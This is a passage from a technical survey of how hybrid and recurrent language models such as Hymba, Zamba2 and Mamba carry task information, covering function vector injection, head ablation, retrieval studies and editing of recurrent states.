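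Injection hardly works in pure Mamba-2, so its small effect on Zamba2's Mamba-2 heads may have the same cause and needn't mean that attention has taken over their role. Hymba is more informative because it uses the original Mamba, where injection works without attention. The weak effect of Hymba's Mamba stream is therefore more likely to come from combining the two kinds of layer.

Zamba2's shared attention block also complicates the count, because the same 32 sets of attention weights appear at six depths and one useful head could appear in the ranking several times. Listing the top heads by position within the block would show whether Zamba2 has many different function vector heads or reuses a few.

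### The effect of averaging in Hymba

Averaging the streams may explain why injecting into both works best in Hymba. Suppose that real examples change the attention stream by $a$ and the Mamba stream by $m$, after normalisation and rescaling. The average then changes by

$$\frac{a+m}{2}$$

Injecting into attention alone can supply at most $a/2$. The Mamba stream still has the value it would have without examples, so $m/2$ is missing. Later layers were trained on averages that contained both changes, so they may respond less well to only one, even if $m$ would be of little use by itself.

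Normalisation could also weaken the injection, as in Mamba-2. If Wang and colleagues add the averages before normalisation, it cancels any change in the length of the whole Mamba stream, but it does not cancel an increase in a few heads' share of the attention stream.

On recall tasks, ablating random heads from outside Hymba's top 20% does more harm than ablating the top heads in its Mamba stream. Wang and colleagues explain this puzzling result in terms of averaging, and suggest that problems arise in layers where their method selects attention heads but not the corresponding Mamba head.

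The random heads may also include Mamba heads that the model needs for other reasons. In a separate test on prompts with correct examples, Wang and colleagues ablated Hymba's heads one at a time. On recall tasks, ablating the Mamba head in the first layer consistently caused the largest loss.

That head probably does something much more basic than carry the task. Dong and colleagues found that without it, Hymba does no better than guessing on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. HellaSwag doesn't require learning a new task from examples, so the head seems necessary for processing language at all.

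The first layer's Mamba head may distort comparisons of the overall importance of Mamba and attention heads. Dong and colleagues report that removing one layer's Mamba head lowers HellaSwag accuracy by 1.1% on average, compared with 0.24% for removing its attention heads. If the Mamba average includes the first layer, a drop there from Hymba's normal score of about 54% to the 25% expected from guessing would contribute about 0.9 percentage points (29 points divided by 32 layers). The Mamba heads in the other layers would then matter about as much as the attention heads.

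Parallel streams can also be merged with trained layers instead of Hymba's simple average. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, trained 17 models on the same data to compare designs. Averaging worked well for commonsense reasoning but less well for finding information in the prompt, where trained layers did better.

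They also found that the outputs of attention and Mamba layers are much less alike in parallel hybrids than in sequential ones. A parallel model's Mamba stream may therefore contain information that its attention stream lacks, and simply averaging the two may make that information harder to use. Testing function vectors in the versions with trained merging, which can combine the streams more flexibly, would show whether attention still carries most of the task information.

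### Retrieval in other hybrids

Most other research on the division of labour in hybrids concerns retrieval, meaning the ability to find a particular item earlier in the prompt. (Many papers call this recall, but it differs from the recall tasks above, where the answer comes from what the model already knows.)

The closest evidence to the function vector tests comes from Zamba2-7B, a larger model in the same family. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) selected nine of the model's attention heads especially important for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They stopped these heads from passing information to the last token and left all the state-space layers unchanged.

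Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, removing three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing, while accuracy on general knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The model evidently kept its knowledge but could no longer connect the right answer to its letter in the prompt. Bick and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on MMLU, so a drop was expected. It is more informative that the state-space layers didn't make up for the loss.

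One reason may be that state-space layers are poor at this operation. In another experiment, Bick and colleagues trained state-space layers separately to imitate the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then assembled them into a model that scored 33% on MMLU. Replacing one layer with the original attention layer raised the score to 50%. Restoring only one of that layer's attention heads raised it from 33% to 44%.

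*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) removed attention from three hybrids with 2, 9 and 51 billion parameters. None could then find a sentence hidden in a long text, even when the prompt contained the text twice. Keeping about 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

Michalak and Abreu also measured broader abilities in the largest of these models, Jamba-Mini-1.6. Removing all attention lowered its MMLU score by about 42 points but its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by only 6.6. The model could still process language, so general damage doesn't explain the loss of retrieval. The researchers conclude that retrieval depends "exclusively" on attention. This claim goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they used one hidden sentence throughout and didn't run the broader tests on the two smaller models.

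A hybrid model may need very few attention heads. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) kept the ten attention heads of Llama 3.2 1B that mattered most for looking up values in a list. They replaced the other 502 with state-space heads and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original. The hybrid matched the original on tests of knowledge and reached 95% of the original's average score on tests that depend more on retrieval.

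Without any attention heads, the model still matched the original on knowledge but scored only 49% on the retrieval tests. Much of that gap comes from the list task, where accuracy was 13% with no attention heads and 99% with ten. On MMLU, ten heads raised accuracy only from 39% to 42%.

In this experiment, Bick and colleagues chose in advance which attention heads to keep, so it doesn't show how a hybrid trained from scratch would divide the work between its attention and state-space layers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that. This group, which is not the one that tested function vectors, trained 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and varied the proportion of attention layers. More attention layers generally improved retrieval but hardly changed language scores.

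Attention can be important for retrieval without being sufficient, and the recurrent layers still mattered. Hybrids built on RetNet, whose layers forget at a fixed rate regardless of content, remained near zero on retrieval even with attention layers added.

Koutsiaris (2026), in *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, found that a small parallel hybrid predicted text much worse without its state-space branch than without attention. This fits a division of labor in which state-space layers handle much of ordinary language processing, but Koutsiaris trained each design only once, and the designs had different numbers of parameters.

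### Whether retrieval and function vectors have the same explanation

Retrieval and function vectors both require moving information from earlier tokens to the last one. The experiment on Zamba2-7B blocked this movement in a few attention heads, which makes the function vector results for Zamba2-1.2B more believable.

However, inferring a task differs from retrieving an exact item. A model can infer from several examples that it should name capitals, without retrieving any one example exactly. Mamba and Mamba-2 match the hybrids on recall tasks with examples, even though state-space models are generally weaker at retrieval. A hybrid could therefore need attention to find a hidden sentence and still use its state-space layers to identify a task. The retrieval studies are consistent with the view that attention carries the task information, but the only direct evidence comes from Hymba and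 Zamba2 1.2B.

Llama 3.2 1B is convenient for testing the connection because researchers have already ranked its heads by both retrieval score and function vector score. The top 2% of each ranking is ten heads. If the two lists are much the same, we can also learn a good deal about function vectors from the retrieval studies. If they differ, one could build two hybrids from Llama, each keeping one set of ten heads, and compare how well they learn from examples.

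No one seems to have published a function vector or task vector test on a larger hybrid. The versions of Zamba2 with 2.7 and 7.4 billion parameters would be the natural place to start, and the 72 models that vary the proportion of attention would also be useful. If models with only one attention layer for every 24 recurrent layers still relied mostly on attention heads for the task, the importance of those heads in Zamba2 would be much harder to attribute to that model's particular design.

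## Task information held in recurrent state

The function vector tests by Wang and colleagues change what heads or layers write at the last token. A recurrent model also carries a state from one token to the next, and that state could contain the task in a form these tests don't detect. A layer reads its state through $C_t$, which depends on the current token, so it can read different information from the same state for different queries. The function vector method averages a layer's output over many queries, so whatever the layer reads differently for each query tends to cancel out.

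The state is also much larger than the output. In Mamba 2.8B, the residual stream has 2,560 numbers at each token, while each layer's state has 81,920 (5,120 channels with 16 numbers each).

### Copying a state between prompts

Suppose a model reads a query with no examples, but one of its layers starts from a state $s$ taken from the end of a prompt with examples. If $h_t^{0}$ is the state the layer would have reached from an empty start, then for the same inputs it now reaches

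$$h_t = \bar A_t \cdots \bar A_1\, s + h_t^{0}$$

Copying a state into one layer amounts to adding a vector that fades as the model processes the query. This resembles injecting a function vector, except that the vector is added to the layer's memory, where it is also available at later tokens.

Copying the states of all layers would be uninformative because a purely recurrent model stores past context only in these states and the last few inputs to each short convolution. If all of that is copied, the model behaves exactly as if it had read the examples, so the test can't fail.

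A useful test has to copy less information, such as the state of a single layer or an average state over many prompts with different examples. The average would preserve mainly what the prompts share. To test whether the model needs the task information in its state, researchers could replace the state with an average over many tasks after the model has read good examples.

### How well recurrent models learn from examples

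A fixed-size state is enough for many of the tasks in this literature. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* compares pretrained Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters against several transformers and RWKV, a recurrent design based on a form of linear attention. It tests them on 27 language tasks with five examples per prompt, following the protocol of Hendel and colleagues. Accuracy rises with model size in every family. Mamba 2.8B does about as well as GPT-J, which has more than twice as many parameters, and better than a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model.

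The paper also examines intermediate vectors, but only in small models with about 9.5 million parameters, trained from scratch to infer numerical functions from examples. It applies the model's own output step to the vector after each layer, then corrects the result with one scale and one shift per task. Because this probe has only two adjustable numbers per task, it can compute little of the answer itself.

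On two kinds of linear regression, each of Mamba's 24 layers removes a roughly constant share of the remaining error. The transformer improves in a similar way. On decision trees, the error stays high in both models for more than half of the layers. When Mamba gets 160 examples of a linear function, four times as many as in training, its middle layers reach a good answer and its later layers make it worse.

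These probes only read information out. They also measure the prediction for one query in the residual stream, not what the recurrent state contains.

Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, trained Mamba and transformers of roughly equal size on a wider range of such problems. Mamba and the transformers did about equally well on linear regression and on imitating small neural networks. Mamba did better when 90% of the examples were meaningless filler, and it also learned sparse parity, where the transformer did no better than guessing. Transformers did better on decision trees and on looking up vectors in a list, which Mamba largely failed to learn.

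The contrast between parity and lookup fits what one would expect of a fixed-size state. In the parity task, each input is a list of ten values of 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The model has to work out which two, and since there are only 45 possible pairs, storing the right one takes less than six bits. The lookup task has 32 pairs of random 20-dimensional vectors, or 1,280 numbers with no shorter summary.

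But a compact task isn't always easy for Mamba. A decision tree in this study has 15 branching points and 16 leaf values, far fewer numbers than the lookup list, yet Mamba still lags behind. The tree may be hard to estimate by updating a running summary one example at a time.

### A weight vector inside the state

Linear regression shows how a recurrent state can represent a task. Each prompt has a hidden weight vector $w$, and every example pairs a random input $x_i$ with the answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* that, under certain assumptions, a one-layer Mamba learns to process such prompts by emulating online gradient descent.

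The layer receives $x_i$ and $y_i$ together. The channel for the answer stores $y_i$ multiplied by $\bar B_i$, which depends on $x_i$, so the state accumulates products of inputs and answers. Let $\tilde h_i$ be the part of this channel's state that the trained model can read out. It changes with each example according to

$$\tilde h_i = \alpha\,\tilde h_{i-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\, y_i x_i$$

where $\alpha$ is slightly below 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. For a query $x_q$, the model then predicts $\alpha\, x_q \cdot \tilde h_N$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

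The products $y_i x_i$ are useful because they average to $w$ when the input's entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, if $w = (2, -1)$, the input $(1, 1)$ has the answer 1 and gives the product $(1, 1)$, while the input $(1, -1)$ has the answer 3 and gives $(3, -3)$. The two products average to $(2, -1)$, which is $w$.

Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ so that the first example counts about half as much as the last. The weights $(1-\alpha)\alpha^i$ then add up to one half, and $\beta$ approaches 2 in long prompts to compensate.

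The regression model's state represents a task in a stronger sense than a function vector does. GPT-J's antonym vector triggers an ability that the model already has, and nobody could work out the opposite of "big" from the vector alone. The regression model's state approximates the function itself, even if that function never occurred in training. Its causal role follows from the formula, since replacing $\tilde h_N$ with another vector would make the model compute a different function in a predictable way.

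The usual function vector method would find nothing here, because random queries average to zero, and so do the model's predictions, whatever $w$ is. A null result from averaging a layer's outputs therefore doesn't rule out a precise task representation in the layer's state.

Jiang and colleagues checked the theory on four-dimensional inputs and prompts with 50 examples. The direction of $\tilde h$ gradually aligned with that of $w$ as the model processed more examples. This measurement only reads out the state, but it is consistent with the causal account in the proof.

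The estimate is crude, however. The proof guarantees an average loss of at most 0.6 in this setting, compared with 2 for always answering zero. When the answers contain no noise, four examples are normally enough to determine a four-dimensional $w$ exactly, but this method still has some error after 50. The 24-layer Mamba in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* comes close to the exact least-squares solution on a related problem, so deeper models must use a better method than one running average.

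The proof also assumes that the layer forgets at a fixed rate, whereas a real Mamba layer adjusts this rate at every token. It therefore shows that training can produce such a representation in a simple case, but it does not show that pretrained language models represent tasks such as translation or finding antonyms this way.

### Transition counts

*From Markov to Laplace* studies a smaller problem, in which the state contains counts. Each sequence follows its own random rule for which symbol tends to come after which, and the model has to infer the rule from the sequence so far. With two symbols, the best estimate in the standard version of the problem is

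$$P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{n_j + 1}{n + 2}$$

where $n$ is how often the current symbol has already been followed by another, and $n_j$ is how often that next symbol was $j$. If 0 has come before 1 three times and before 0 once, the estimate for 1 after a new 0 is 4/6.

A trained one-layer Mamba-2 model matches this estimate closely. The paper proves that a simplified version can match it exactly by keeping transition counts in its state. The short convolution combines the previous symbol with the current one, so the layer can add one to the count for that transition. The readout then selects the counts for the current symbol. In trained models, the factor that shrinks the old state stays close to 1, as expected if the model must keep every count.

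The paper then adds a special symbol after which a new rule applies. The trained model sets the factor to zero at that symbol, which erases the old counts. This is good evidence that the state tracks the current task, although it comes from observing the model rather than editing the counts.

Such a representation can quickly become too large. If the next symbol depends on the previous $k$ symbols, there are $2^k$ contexts to count. The paper proves that a recurrent model of any depth can approximate the best estimate only if the size of its state in bits grows at least in proportion to $2^k$.

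### Averaged states in a pretrained Mamba

*State Soup* (Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published test for a function vector in the recurrent state. It used Mamba 2.8B and the six main tasks of Todd and colleagues to build a library of states, each taken after the model had read 32 examples of one task.

Pióro and colleagues first tested whether they could read the task from the state by comparing new states with the library at layer 32 of 64. After two examples, the most similar library state reliably came from the right task, and for some tasks one example was enough. States form clusters by task in a two-dimensional plot, but so do the states for tasks that Mamba can't learn, so the clusters may partly reflect the words in the prompt, such as French answers, rather than the rule that connects them.

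Their other experiments were causal. They divided 32 examples into groups, ran the model on each group separately, averaged the resulting states and started the test query from the average. With four examples per group, this worked about as well as reading all the examples in one sequence, or slightly better. They also averaged the state from a few examples with the most similar state in the library. This improved accuracy, especially when the model had seen only a few examples. The library and the test questions came from separate halves of each dataset, so the model couldn't look up the answers.

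The task information in Mamba's states therefore survives averaging and affects later answers. But the average may not contain a separate, compact representation of the task. Within one layer, a state is a sum of what the layer wrote for each token, so an average of eight states still contains all 32 examples, each at an eighth of its strength. Averaging over hundreds of prompts, one layer at a time, would be a better test, because any single example would contribute very little. Pióro and colleagues also report combining a state from counting in English with one from English-to-French translation, and the model then continued "fourteen" with "quinze". They tuned the weights of the combination for this case and did not measure how often it works.

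*Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) shows that states from Mamba-2 can also be pooled after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model reads documents separately and answers questions from their combined states, often as well as when it reads the documents together. This result concerns the content of documents rather than tasks, and it doesn't show whether pooling works without fine-tuning.

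### Steering Mamba and RWKV through the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, edited the states of Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B after fine-tuning both on chat data. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as agreeing to be modified. For each behaviour, they took the average state after answers that showed it, subtracted the average state after answers that didn't, and added the difference to the model's state.

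State steering changed the behaviour of both models. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because changing the residual stream already changes the state. The effects were modest. Residual-stream steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data.

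In an example closer to a task, they took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state just before the model's response to a request for a story about dogs. RWKV wrote the story in French. A single addition was enough because the state carries it forward, whereas residual-stream steering usually adds the vector again at every new token. This shows a causal effect, but in only one example, and the vector comes from instructions rather than worked examples.

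Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report larger practical gains from a different kind of intervention. Multiplying selected activations in the recurrent blocks by 2 or 5 raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The multiplication is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about which task to perform.

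### Reading a concept and changing it

The most detailed comparison of readouts and interventions on recurrent state concerns concepts rather than tasks. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, measured the average effect of small changes in a layer's state on the model's later output. This gave them a direction in the state for each word, which they used to look for concepts and to edit them.

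In one prompt, Mamba-2 has to name the country that borders the state containing the Space Needle. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but at layer 28 "Seattle" ranks first in the recurrent state from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns at the last token. A concept can therefore be readable in the recurrent state when it is not readable in the residual stream, though the reverse happened in another example.

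To test whether such information affects the answer, Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another:

$$s' = s + (s \cdot a)(b - a)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the directions for the old and new concepts, each of length one. If the hidden step in a question is Brazil, changing it to Mexico should change the answer to "Spanish". In a separate test, they added a word's direction to the state and asked the model to name the word.

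| Model | Task types where the state reveals more than the residual stream | Answers changed as intended | Added word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8B | 5 of 6 | 7 of 90 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 90 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 5 of 6 | 19 of 90 | 49 of 101 |

Only the last two columns give causal evidence. Control edits changed one of 90 answers in both Mamba and Mamba-3. The unedited models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so 19 successes in Mamba-3 is a substantial effect.

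Mamba-2 has the most readable state by this measure, but editing it hardly changes the answers. Function vector injection also had little effect in Mamba-2, though the two failures may have different causes. Nemotron 3.5, a much larger hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, named 93 of 99 added words, so the type of layer alone doesn't explain the failure to name them. The Mamba-2 edit also used directions calculated slightly differently, so the comparison between models isn't exact.

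Editing more of the model doesn't necessarily help. With a variant of the edit that always pushes towards the new concept, changing only Mamba-3's state produced the intended answer in 16 of 90 cases, while changing the state and the residual stream together produced it in none. Across the models, this variant often led to the new concept itself being output, such as "Mexico", instead of being used to reach the intended answer, "Spanish".
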